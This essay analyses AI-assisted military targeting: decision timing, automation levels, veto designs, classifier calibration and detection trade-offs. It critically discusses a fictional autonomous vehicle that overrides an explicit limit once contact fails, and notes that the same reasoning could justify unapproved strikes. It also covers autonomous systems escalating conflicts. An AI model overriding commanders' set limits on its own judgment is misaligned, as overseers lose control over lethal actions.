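In the example, the weapon hits as soon as the crew decides. Suppose instead that the nearest aircraft is 20 minutes away. If the decision takes three minutes, the chance that the target is still there when the aircraft arrives is about 20 percent. Cutting the decision to three seconds raises that chance to about 25 percent. Leaving the decision at three minutes but keeping the aircraft ten minutes closer raises it to about 41 percent.

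Some years before September 2001, the United States used satellite-phone data to aim Tomahawk missiles at an Afghan camp that Osama bin Laden was expected to visit, but he had changed his plans by the time they were fired (CNA, *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war*). The armed Predator drone, which the CIA used to kill an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen in 2002, removed much of the delay between finding a target and striking it because the aircraft watching the target also carried the missile. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes the same problem with nuclear missiles on trucks. An attacker who knows where one is must still pass the position to a weapon and get the weapon there, and by then the truck may have moved.

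In 2022, Russian artillery often took up to four hours to answer a request for fire. CEPA, a Washington think tank, traces the delays to a shortage of drones, broken communications, unclear responsibilities and slow analysis. Russia became much faster by sending its units large numbers of drones, including loitering munitions, which can look for a target and then crash into it. The limits that remained in 2024 were systems that did not work together, slow transfer of target data and poorly trained staff, none of which faster approval would have fixed.

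Political approval can be the slowest step, and commanders can shorten it by settling in advance who may approve what. A commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, argues that doing so protects time for deliberation, and that the 2026 campaign in Iran left too little time for it.

Some steps can get faster at almost no risk. The head of US Air Force special operations credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A false warning might send a crew on a detour, so checking each one before sending it would gain little.

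### "Could we strike" and "should we"

All these calculations assume that hitting the right target is a gain. Under British targeting doctrine, according to War on the Rocks, the legal adviser answers whether the force could strike in compliance with international law, and the policy adviser answers whether it should.

In the article's hypothetical case, a commander responsible for many coalition deaths is in a compound in a crowded district. Staff have positively identified him, and the expected civilian harm is within the limits of proportionality. But the compound is close to a cultural site, and he is in touch with a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire. He then prepares to leave for an unknown destination. Measured by how long the target will be available, the decision could hardly be more urgent. Yet if the strike would wreck the ceasefire talks, it may do more harm than good,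 and striking sooner or more accurately would not help.

A quick, lawful strike can make later strikes harder. In 1991, American aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, an arguably lawful target, and killed hundreds of civilians. According to US Air Force doctrine quoted by Just Security, the deaths hampered strikes near the centre of the city for the rest of the war.

Staff can answer some of the "should we" question beforehand, for instance by listing people and places that need higher approval. The secret talks are harder to plan for because few people know about them, and quite possibly nobody has entered them in the targeting software. Someone who knows about them has to see the nomination in time to object.

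### The competitive argument

Advocates of speed reply that an army's adversaries also help set the pace. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, software can cut the time needed to observe events and make sense of them to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person sits at the "decide" step. Better tools can make that person faster but can't remove the limit. On this view, an adversary who removes the person from that step will be faster by orders of magnitude, so a review step can be both a safeguard and a serious handicap.

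The piece limits this to a specific class of decisions and starts with computer security. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who sends every repair to a person for approval may well be attacked before the flaw is fixed.

Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, apply the argument to armed forces more broadly. They expect militaries that combine people and machines well to decide faster, on a larger scale and with fewer casualties than those that don't. In its AI strategy, which CNA quotes, the American defence department states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That sentence seems to be about how fast to adopt AI, though, and a force that adopts a system quickly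 can still use it slowly.

The argument holds when each side's next move depends on the other's last one and both moves come within seconds. It is much weaker for a target like a warehouse, which stays in place however fast the enemy's software is. Many cases lie in between, such as two artillery units hunting each other, and the worked example can be adjusted for them. Suppose that during the five minutes of checking, the crew runs a 10 percent risk of losing something worth as much as the launcher. Waiting then scores 0.1 less, so it is better only if the harm from a wrong strike is more than about half the gain from hitting the launcher, up from about a tenth. Competition can therefore change the answer, but someone has to estimate the risk of waiting, because the enemy's speed alone does not determine whether the crew should wait.

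The faster side may not keep its lead. Kaushal and colleagues expect forces that cannot match a new way of fighting to look for ways around it, for example by attacking the smaller number of operators in their barracks. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy centre in London, distinguishes tempo from the speed at which a unit turns battlefield experience into new tactics and equipment, and considers this speed of adaptation decisive in Ukraine. Having a person spend two minutes on each target does not slow adaptation much.

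War on the Rocks calls the competitive argument incomplete. It argues that democracies will never outdo authoritarian states in the unconstrained use of force, and that restraint holds their alliances together and sustains support at home. The article doesn't measure how many allies a country loses after a bad strike. But a country that fights from other countries' bases depends on those countries, and the Modern War Institute at West Point includes host nations' confidence and alliance politics among the systems that made military power usable in the Iran war.

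### Fast systems that react to each other

When both sides respond quickly, they face a danger that would not exist if only one did. Suppose each side's defences return fire automatically ten seconds after a hit. If a faulty sensor starts an exchange, the two sides will have fired a total of 30 times in the five minutes that a person might need to discover the fault.

In a 2020 wargame by RAND, an American research institute, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. They described the work as exploratory.

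Horowitz extends this worry to nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours might give subordinates the authority to launch, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. A system that leaves no time for such a judgment would be more dangerous. But Horowitz also thinks AI could help by detecting a real launch sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. He finds no empirical evidence yet that could settle the question.

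CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an experiment that gives some evidence against the gloomier view. In 2023, 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security managed an invented crisis between two nuclear powers. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same information, except that only one group knew the rival's AI capabilities. The rival's moves were scripted and grew steadily more aggressive. In the opening round, the groups' choices did not differ statistically significantly, and over 60 percent of players in each group chose more than one kind of measure from a menu of diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.

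With 29 players, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. People made all the decisions at their own pace, so the experiment tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes experienced officials more aggressive. Such uncertainty does not seem to have that effect. The RAND game concerned machines that act before officials can intervene, so both results could be correct.

### Whether speed has changed the outcome of campaigns

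The 2026 war with Iran is the obvious test of how much speed a targeting decision needs. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. According to The Washington Institute, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the forces, said they had met their military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region.

Nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. In July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Software that finds targets faster helps little when a commander is running out of targets worth hitting. Stocks of munitions and interceptors were also shrinking, and short-range missiles on mobile launchers could survive even under constant surveillance, as CNA notes.

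Just Security concludes that the opening attack outpaced Iran's ability to respond, but that the advantage "rapidly decayed" because no further operation was ready to exploit the confusion. In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, coalition forces were in place to exploit the effects of early air strikes. Washington's aims in Iran also shifted during the war, which makes it hard to say what would have counted as success.

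Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that most critics see tactical success without major strategic gains, but that Lance Gordon believes the strikes will limit Iran's military power indefinitely, much as the United States contained Iraq after 1991. Even if Gordon is right, the reason might be the amount of destruction rather than its pace, and nobody can rerun the war with slower targeting to find out.

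In Ukraine both sides learned to strike quickly, and for a long time this mainly helped the defender. Drones watch and attack anything that moves within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War, and neither side had managed a large manoeuvre since late 2023. Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, according to the analysis site Re: Russia, even though it was targeting much faster than in 2022. Tollast writes in *Four Years After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* that each side copies the other's innovations, so neither has gained a decisive edge.

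Russia gained only 46 square miles in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 1,874 in all of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles*. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War attributes this to Ukrainian drones that can now hit supply routes well behind the front. In September, after drones had weakened Russian supply lines near Lyman, Ukrainian infantry and armour attacked, and by mid-October their commander said they had retaken 107 square miles. As in Iraq in 2003, ground forces were ready to exploit the strikes. Barros's explanation depends on the drones' range, and supply roads, like warehouses, are fixed targets.

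## Dividing decisions between people and machines

Even when a unit knows how many minutes it has for a decision, it must still settle whether a person or software makes it. In a machine-assisted human decision, a person decides using information or options that software has prepared. In a human-assisted machine decision, software decides within limits, and people set those limits, answer its queries or stop it. Most systems fall between these two ends of the range, often at different points for different steps.

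### Ten levels and four kinds of work

For a long time, engineers assigned each task by asking whether people or machines do it better. In a well-known list from the 1950s, people are better at judgment, improvisation and inductive reasoning, and machines at speed, force and deduction. Bode (2025) reports in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the British defence ministry still used this principle in a 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming. Critics cited by Bode object that giving one task to a machine changes the tasks left to people. For example, an analyst who no longer searches video has to monitor the software that does, and people are bad at monitoring systems that nearly always work.

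Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, approached the problem through underwater robots that an operator steers from a distance. Divers were reaching their limits, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone, so people and computers had to share it. In one system from the same laboratory at MIT, the operator programmed a mechanical arm to turn a nut, tug at it and keep turning until it came free. The operator could take back control at any point by pulling a stick. Sheridan and Verplank described such mixtures with a scale of ten levels, best known in the wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase:

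| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
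| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale resembles a ladder with full automation at the top, and on it every gain for the computer is a loss for the person. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. In a debate covered in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan doubted that dividing work between people and automation could become a science, and expected it to remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

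A single scale also leaves out how software limits what people consider. Software that searches 50,000 square kilometres and shows an analyst 40 vehicles, without proposing anything, is at level 1 because the analyst makes the whole decision unaided, even though the software has determined which vehicles anyone will consider.

Parasuraman and colleagues separated four kinds of work (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each its own level of automation. Judging by its public demonstrations, the Maven Smart System would rank high on gathering and analysis, but no higher than the middle on deciding and acting, because the user still picks the course of action.

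"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes judging a design first by its effect on the person's performance, and then by the machine's reliability and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time may still be a poor choice if the analysts who work with it forget how to read a radar image.

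### One truck, five designs

At two in the morning, a drone films a truck parked by the trees outside the port town. The truck belongs to a crew repairing the town's water main and has long metal pipes on its roof. The software labels it a rocket launcher, with a score of 80 percent. Nobody on the staff knows the label is wrong, and the truck may drive off within ten minutes.

If the software only sorts data, it might list 40 vehicles that moved after dark, with the truck third, and leave an analyst to decide whether to nominate any of them. The analyst has until the truck moves to decide, and needs to know what the list leaves out, such as roads that no camera covered. An analyst who mistakes the pipes for launch rails still has to persuade other staff, any of whom might know about the water main. The analyst is more likely to miss a real launcher. At two minutes a vehicle, the analyst gets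 through 15 of the 40 in half an hour, and a launcher in 31st place may be gone before anyone looks at it.

Software that recommends one option takes over more of the reasoning, and the typical failure is a sensible plan for striking the wrong target. The screen now proposes a strike on the truck by the nearest aircraft, eight minutes away. The reviewer has a few minutes before the plan goes out of date to understand both the truck and the recommendation, including whether the software chose that aircraft for its speed, its fuel or its smaller bomb, and which option came second. Sending the drone lower for a better look might be wiser than any strike, but that option won't appear if the software compares only weapons.

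If the designers add a button that sends the order, the software acts once a person approves. This saves the minutes that staff would have spent writing up the plan, but it also removes their chance to notice the pipes. The reviewer is now the last check and needs to know what the label is based on, how old the pictures are and who is nearby. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, cite a common premise of the debate, that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding why, is not an acceptable level of human control. If the reviewer is too busy to decide before the truck leaves, there is no strike, so overload lets launchers escape. Careless approval can lead to a strike on a repair crew, under an order that bears the reviewer's name.

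When the software strikes unless a reviewer vetoes it, any strike the reviewer doesn't examine in time goes ahead. Suppose the reviewer has two minutes to stop each strike and needs one minute to examine it. If six nominations arrive together, the reviewer examines two and the other four go ahead. If a fifth of nominations are wrong, every five such bursts produce about four wrong strikes that nobody examined. Under the approval design, the unexamined nominations would have waited in a queue. The reviewer needs to know everything an approver needs to know, and also that the countdown has started. Unless the designers make lost contact stop the strike, it will also go ahead if the radio fails and the reviewer can't send a veto.

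Software can also act within set limits and refer only uncertain cases to a person. Beforehand, a commander sets an area, a period and a minimum score of, say, 90 percent. The truck scores 80, so the case goes to a reviewer, who may spot the pipes. From another angle it might have scored 93 and received no review. The commander has hours to think but must foresee the night's traffic, including repair crews. The reviewer has a minute or two to decide, with little sense of what is ordinary because only the odd cases are referred. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed the usual practice of leaving people responsible for abnormal conditions and warned that automation may expand the problems with human operators rather than remove them.

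On the ten-level scale, a system recommends an action at level 4, acts on approval at level 5 and acts unless vetoed at level 6. The step from 5 to 6 matters far more for safety than the step from 4 to 5, because a level 6 system acts even if the person does nothing. A level 6 system that carries out strikes is already an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, and so is a system that fires within preset limits.

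The same designs are nearly harmless when the action is turning a camera, since the worst result is that the camera points at the wrong place. A force could reasonably let software steer the drone within limits and still require explicit approval for a strike. The choice for each step should depend on what a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

### What "in the loop" leaves out

The usual terms obscure most of these differences. A human is "in the loop" whether the software sorts data, recommends an option or acts once a person approves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) opens with a statement by Admiral Brad Cooper that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools can turn hours or even days of work into seconds. That could describe an analyst who has half an hour to study a list of vehicles or an officer who has ten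 seconds to decide whether to press a button. "On the loop" is just as vague, because a person may have ten minutes to veto an action or only a few seconds. "Out of the loop" applies whether or not anyone thought carefully about the limits beforehand.

Bode adds that the phrase directs attention to the end of the process and away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. A person added at the end may be there mainly for reassurance.

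Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, offer something more precise. They work at Dstl and draw on NATO research that describes human control along six dimensions:

- how freely the person can choose among the possible courses of action
- how far the person can change what the system does
- whether there is time to do so
- how well the person understands the situation
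- how well the person understands the system
- how well the person can predict what the system will do

People can have more or less power to stop a strike, time to decide and understanding of the software's choice, and asking whether a human is in the loop doesn't reveal how much of each they have. For example, an officer with ten seconds and a button has full power to stop a strike on a truck, but has very little time and may have no understanding of why the software chose that truck.

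### Adjusting the checks to each target

The five designs set rules in advance for dividing the work. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written at the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff proposed varying the amount of checking from target to target. They expected a large war to produce thousands of targets a day and worried that analysts would face a backlog of detections. They argued that a single cut-off score would not solve this, because a high one would overwhelm the analysts and a low one would let errors through.

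Their controller chooses one of three levels of human involvement based on the algorithm's confidence that it has found a target and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets on a dial. At the maximum level, a person verifies every step before the file moves on. At the moderate level, a person steps in only if the confidence score or the assessed risk of collateral damage fails a strict threshold. At the minimum level, software handles detection, choice of weapon and the check for unintended harm. At every level, a person makes the final decision to fire.

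The controller uses fuzzy logic, a method that lets a number belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. This gives four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A set of rules gives each combination a value, with 1 for maximum human involvement, 0.5 for moderate and 0 for minimum. Suppose the relevant rules are these:

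| | Low risk tolerance | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate confidence | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High confidence | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted average is 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0), or 0.5. Results from 0.25 to 0.75 mean moderate involvement, so a person inspects the file if it fails a threshold. If the commander turns the dial from 33 to 66, which counts as half moderate and half high, the average drops to 0.125 and the same truck in the same pictures gets minimum involvement.

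The idea is attractive because it directs scarce human attention to the cases with the most doubt. Lowrance and colleagues want commanders to be able to accept more risk when an enemy is about to overrun their troops, and less in a crowded city. But a single risk setting combines risks to different people. Raising it may protect the troops by allowing earlier shots, while the extra errors fall on people near the target. The legal duty to presume that a person of doubtful status is a civilian stays the same at every setting.

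The proposal also relies heavily on the final human decision, which Lowrance and colleagues call a failsafe and use to justify skipping earlier checks. At the minimum level, however, the officer who authorises the strike receives a file that nobody has checked, and checking it properly would use up the time the software saved. The file should at least show which steps a person verified. Lowrance and colleagues had not yet tested the controller experimentally and suggested doing so next.

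### When the confidence is wrong

This scheme works only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 95 percent of the objects it scores at 95 percent are what it labels them. Lowrance and colleagues treat the scores as probabilities. The scores usually come from softmax, a function that rescales a network's raw outputs so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The rescaling makes the scores look like probabilities, but it does not guarantee that labels scored at 0.95 will be right 95 percent of the time.

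According to the paper, a classifier trained on summer pictures of vehicles in the open is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden vehicles in winter. Its scores may stay high even when it is wrong.

Suppose 1,000 nominations arrive after the first snow, and 600 of them score 95 percent and skip the early checks. If the scores are well calibrated, 30 of the 600 are wrong, but if the classifier is now right only 80 percent of the time, 120 are wrong. A commander who accepted one error in 20 would then be getting one in five without having changed the setting. The analysts would still receive the other 400, files would move at the usual speed, and nothing on the screen would look different.

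Staff could discover this by checking a random 50 of the 600. They would find two or three errors if the scores were well calibrated, but about ten with the winter classifier. With well-calibrated scores, that many errors would occur by chance in less than one in a thousand such checks.

When scores are too low, analysts get easy cases that don't need a check. The extra work matters most when an analyst is already close to full load.

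### Control before the system is used

Boardman and McNeish think discussions of control focus too much on the moment of use. Live supervision is sometimes impossible because the enemy jams the link, the threat arrives too fast, or one person has too many systems to watch. Control then has to come earlier, from the people who write the requirements, choose the training data, test the system, train its users and set the rules of engagement. Commanders decide where and for how long to use the system, and afterwards the users report failures so that engineers can correct them.

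To make this practical, they give sample requirements with blanks. One requires a system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do and act. The buyer has to replace the bracket with a number and a test. For the veto design, the test might be whether a trained reviewer can examine each of six nominations that arrive together before its window closes. The two-minute window in the example would fail because the reviewer reached only two of the six.

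The case for early control is strong, and a system that acts within limits depends on it almost entirely. But people who wrote requirements three years ago could not have known that a repair crew would be present tonight. When many people share control, each may also assume that somebody else has dealt with a danger. Boardman and McNeish mention the "moral crumple zone", a term for a person who takes the blame for a system without having had much power over it. The last reviewer in a long chain could easily end up in that position. Boardman and McNeish also leave open how to reassess control quickly during an operation, and how to keep it when several systems interact unexpectedly.

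### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that commanders should direct autonomous machines through mission command instead of step-by-step control. Under mission command, a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to do the job. Many Western armies already lead people this way and hold the commander responsible for the result. The paper argues that a machine that needs constant supervision loses much of the benefit of autonomy, and that an enemy can attack its radio link.

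They illustrate it with a fictional driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle's software offers three routes, and the commander picks the one with some cover. The commander wants to be told at once if the risk of detection rises above the agreed limit, or if a change of route adds more than 5 percent to the journey time. Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to detect, so it slows down, which adds 2 or 3 percent, and carries on. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 percent. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves the decision afterwards.

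Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success, and for a soldier who needs surgery it probably is. But the software had to consult the commander only while the radio worked, and after that it put the commander's broader purpose ahead of an explicit limit. If the vehicle carried a weapon and its purpose was to stop the rocket fire, the same reasoning could justify strikes that the commander had never agreed to. The example does not transfer easily to targeting, though, because a weapon that loses contact can usually hold fire, whereas a passenger may die if an ambulance stops.

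The paper is also optimistic about what machines can do. In 2020, Robert Bunker judged that machines could only partly meet principles such as shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change these judgments to a qualified "yes", based on recent progress in AI, their reading of the literature and the ambulance story they invented. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured machine understanding.

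Commanders check a junior officer's understanding with a back brief. Madison and colleagues describe the officer explaining the plan in detail, including routes and risks. The fictional vehicle also gives a back brief. But a language model may restate an order perfectly while the vehicle does something else, so evaluators would need to see how the vehicle behaves over many trials.

### Influence before approval

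Bode questions the assumption in most military thinking about these systems that people direct machines from above. In Bode's view, agency (the capacity to make choices and act) is distributed, arising from the interaction between people and software. People shape the software when they label its training data, and the software then shapes what people notice. Someone has decided what a launcher looks like before the reviewer sees the truck, and the label "launcher" may make the pipes look more like rails to the reviewer.

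Anna Rosalie Greipl warns in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that software looking for threats in the way people walk may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its training data. The mistake may go unnoticed if the result matches what the reviewer already suspects. Greipl therefore doubts that extra time for review will be enough by itself.

Peter Layton argues in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* that designers can and should choose how much weight to give the human and the machine. Otherwise, things that are easy to count may dominate. By Layton's account, foot soldiers in Gaza were easier to find than senior commanders and came to fill the target lists, although they mattered less strategically.

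Software differs from the staff who have always chosen what to show commanders, because a commander can ask a staff officer why a file is on the desk and judge the answer. The idea is more open to the objection that it gives an evaluator little to act on, because if influence is everywhere, it is hard to know where to intervene. Bode suggests mapping each interaction by how far it leans towards the machine, and worrying less about software that processes data than about software that nominates targets. This advice is useful, but it is close to Parasuraman and colleagues' earlier recommendation to assign each kind of work its own level of automation.

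### The triage trap

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes how software can settle a decision early by determining which options reach the commander. For example, a commander might approve the one highlighted building without knowing that the software discarded three others, or that the drone could have made another pass. This differs from automation bias, in which a person sees the alternatives but gives the machine's suggestion too much weight. Training people to be sceptical helps with automation bias, but it can't show them options the software has left out. If the best option is missing in 10 percent of cases, even a commander with perfect judgment can choose it in at most 90 percent.

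Talbert saw something similar in a training exercise while playing for the enemy side. That side's software was searching a hotel's camera feeds for a member of the opposing team, who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The software moved that camera's feed below others that seemed to match better. An analyst found the person only by rewinding the footage by hand after another sensor suggested that someone had left. Talbert also cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew strikes away from real equipment. One anecdote and some second-hand reports show how an enemy could exploit the problem, but not how common it is.

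Talbert's main remedy is for military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty. Other safeguards apply at the point of decision:

- one person finds the target and another authorises the strike
- the software hides its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment
- questioning a target takes no more clicks than approving it
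- the person who authorises a strike states in one sentence why the target qualifies now

These measures require staff and time, and Talbert accepts that some would have to be dropped in missile defence. People under pressure may also paste in the same one-sentence reason every time.

Showing more options does not always lead to better decisions, either. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment on a simulated control task, people and software that generated options together did significantly worse than either did alone. Letting the software select the option reduced people's workload and improved their grasp of the situation, but raised performance only slightly. These results may not carry over to targeting, but they are a reason to test Talbert's main remedy before making it a rule, and to try simpler versions, such as having the commander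 write down one option before the software shows any.

A commander also cannot look at everything, so someone or something has to reduce thousands of objects to a few. Human staff did this long before software. An evaluator can ask what the screen must always include, such as the second-best target, waiting, and not striking at all. Waiting would have been the right choice for the truck by the trees, but a screen that compared only weapons would not have included it.

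## Measuring speed against accuracy

Choosing between a person and software for a decision also requires knowing how often each is wrong and how long each takes. A single measurement of speed and accuracy for each can mislead. Suppose one analyst spends ten seconds on each picture and is right 80 percent of the time, while another spends a minute and is right 95 percent of the time. The two may be equally good, because the first might also reach 95 percent with a minute per picture. Psychologists therefore test the same people on the same task under several deadlines and plot accuracy against time. A fair comparison of two systems needs both curves, or at least results at the same speed.

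### How people trade time for accuracy

The best-known explanation of the curve is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. It treats a choice between two answers as a running total of noisy evidence. Suppose an analyst must decide whether a picture shows a launcher or a van. Something that looks like a rail raises the total, and something that looks like a shop sign lowers it. The total starts at zero, and the analyst answers "launcher" when it reaches an upper boundary at +*a* or "van" when it reaches a lower one at −*a*. Because the evidence is noisy, the total sometimes reaches the wrong boundary.

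The size of *a* is the amount of evidence the analyst demands before answering. The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer, so it is high for a clear picture and low for a blurred one. The noise, *s*, is the size of the random fluctuations. If the analyst starts with no leaning either way, then

error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2*av*/*s*²))

average decision time = (*a* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

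Here e is about 2.718, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. The time excludes the few tenths of a second anyone needs to see the picture and press a key.

Take *s* = 1 and *v* = 0.5, with time in seconds. A hasty analyst who sets *a* at 1 makes errors at a rate of 1 ÷ (1 + e), or 27 percent, and takes 2 × tanh(0.5), or 0.9 seconds. More cautious analysts do better:

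| Evidence demanded (*a*) | Wrong answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.9 seconds |
| 2 | 12% | 3.0 seconds |
| 3 | 5% | 5.4 seconds |
| 4 | 2% | 7.7 seconds |

The first two extra seconds prevent 15 mistakes in every 100 pictures. Going from 5.4 to 7.7 seconds prevents only three.

A sharper camera or a better-organised file can make people both faster and more accurate, whereas changing the deadline only trades one for the other. If *v* doubles to 1 and *a* stays at 2, wrong answers drop from 12 percent to 2 percent and the average time drops from 3.0 seconds to 1.9. If the picture contains no useful evidence, *v* is zero and half the answers are wrong however long the analyst looks. The Marine officer who saw four men enter a house on a poor video feed was close to this situation.

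An analyst who expects launchers starts nearer the upper boundary. With *a* at 2 and *v* at 0.5, starting the total at 1 instead of 0 lowers the share of launchers missed from 12 percent to 3 percent, but raises the share of vans mistaken for launchers to 36 percent.

The model fits best when a decision takes a second or two and is based on one look. It fits a 20-minute review of a target file less well, because the reviewer may phone the translator or ask for another drone pass, and one answer can settle the matter. The formulas can't predict how many more errors a unit would make if it cut its legal check from five minutes to 30 seconds. To find out, an evaluator would have to test reviewers on files with known answers under several time limits.

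### Why software has a different curve

Giving software more time usually does little to improve its accuracy. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes a shepherd who walked into view just as American forces were about to launch a drone strike. The analyst took 40 seconds to notice him. The Maven team's software, later run on the same video, detected him in less than a second. Another 39 seconds on the same frame would have added nothing, because an ordinary image classifier does one fixed calculation per image. Language models that reason before answering are a partial exception, since they often do better with more computing time.

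Combining several video frames can make a classifier more accurate. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026), Manson says that Maven's first algorithms judged each frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and the analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the algorithms. Pooling frames works rather like the running total in the drift-diffusion model. If a classifier is right on 70 percent of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine frames is right 90 percent of the time. But frames taken a fraction of a second apart mostly share the same errors, so water pipes that look like launch rails in the first frame will probably look like rails in the next eight.

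Many of the errors therefore originate before anyone uses the software. Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the NGA, describes several in *Sensing the Threat*. Intelligence analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank, but a targeting decision may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, two similar Russian models. That takes images with detailed labels, including images of things that are not targets. A single Maven algorithm could need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and people have to do this slow work months before the software can give fast answers. Secrecy rules routinely keep developers from getting the images they need, and approval procedures prevent them from updating a model while the enemy changes its camouflage.

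Models trained on accurately labelled data may still fail if the data comes from a different setting. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 percent. Military Times reports that Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data.

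Retraining can fix such errors, sometimes quickly. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recounts that in early 2022 the models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. American staff gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the algorithms overnight on the column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and began to find targets. However, that column was hard to miss and staff knew the models were failing, whereas a failure nobody notices would not prompt retraining.

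### Ninety correct nominations and 495 false ones

Even with a well-trained detector, someone has to choose the score threshold for flagging an object rather than ignoring it. The consequences of that choice depend heavily on how rare real targets are.

Suppose a drone records 10,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets. A detector finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other objects. It makes 90 correct nominations (0.90 × 100) and 495 false ones (0.05 × 9,900), and it misses ten targets. Only about 15 percent of its 585 nominations are correct.

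A supplier could truthfully call this detector 95 percent accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly. But a program that never flags anything would be 99 percent accurate while finding no targets. Recall and precision are more useful measures. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, here 90 percent. Precision is the share of its nominations that are right, here 15 percent.

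Moving the threshold improves one figure at the expense of the other. With invented but plausible numbers for the same detector:

| Threshold | Recall | Other objects wrongly flagged | Correct nominations | False nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 97 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 70% | 1% | 70 | 99 | 41% |

At a minute each, the 585 nominations at the medium threshold take nearly ten hours to review. Lowering the threshold finds seven more targets but adds 990 false nominations, which take another 16.5 hours to review. The detector runs equally fast at every threshold, so the trade-off between speed and accuracy arises in human review.

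The same detector's precision also changes with the share of objects that are valid targets. If half of the 10,000 objects were valid targets, as they might be in a collection of test images, the detector would make 4,500 correct nominations and 250 false ones, for a precision of 95 percent. If an army bought the detector on the strength of that test and flew it over a town, 85 percent of its nominations would be wrong.

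This helps explain why people planning for a war in the Pacific told Manson they would accept more recognition errors at sea than in a city. Once civilian ships have had time to leave a stretch of water, they argued, nearly everything left in it belongs to the enemy. The reasoning is sound unless a fishing crew never got the warning, which the detector won't reveal.

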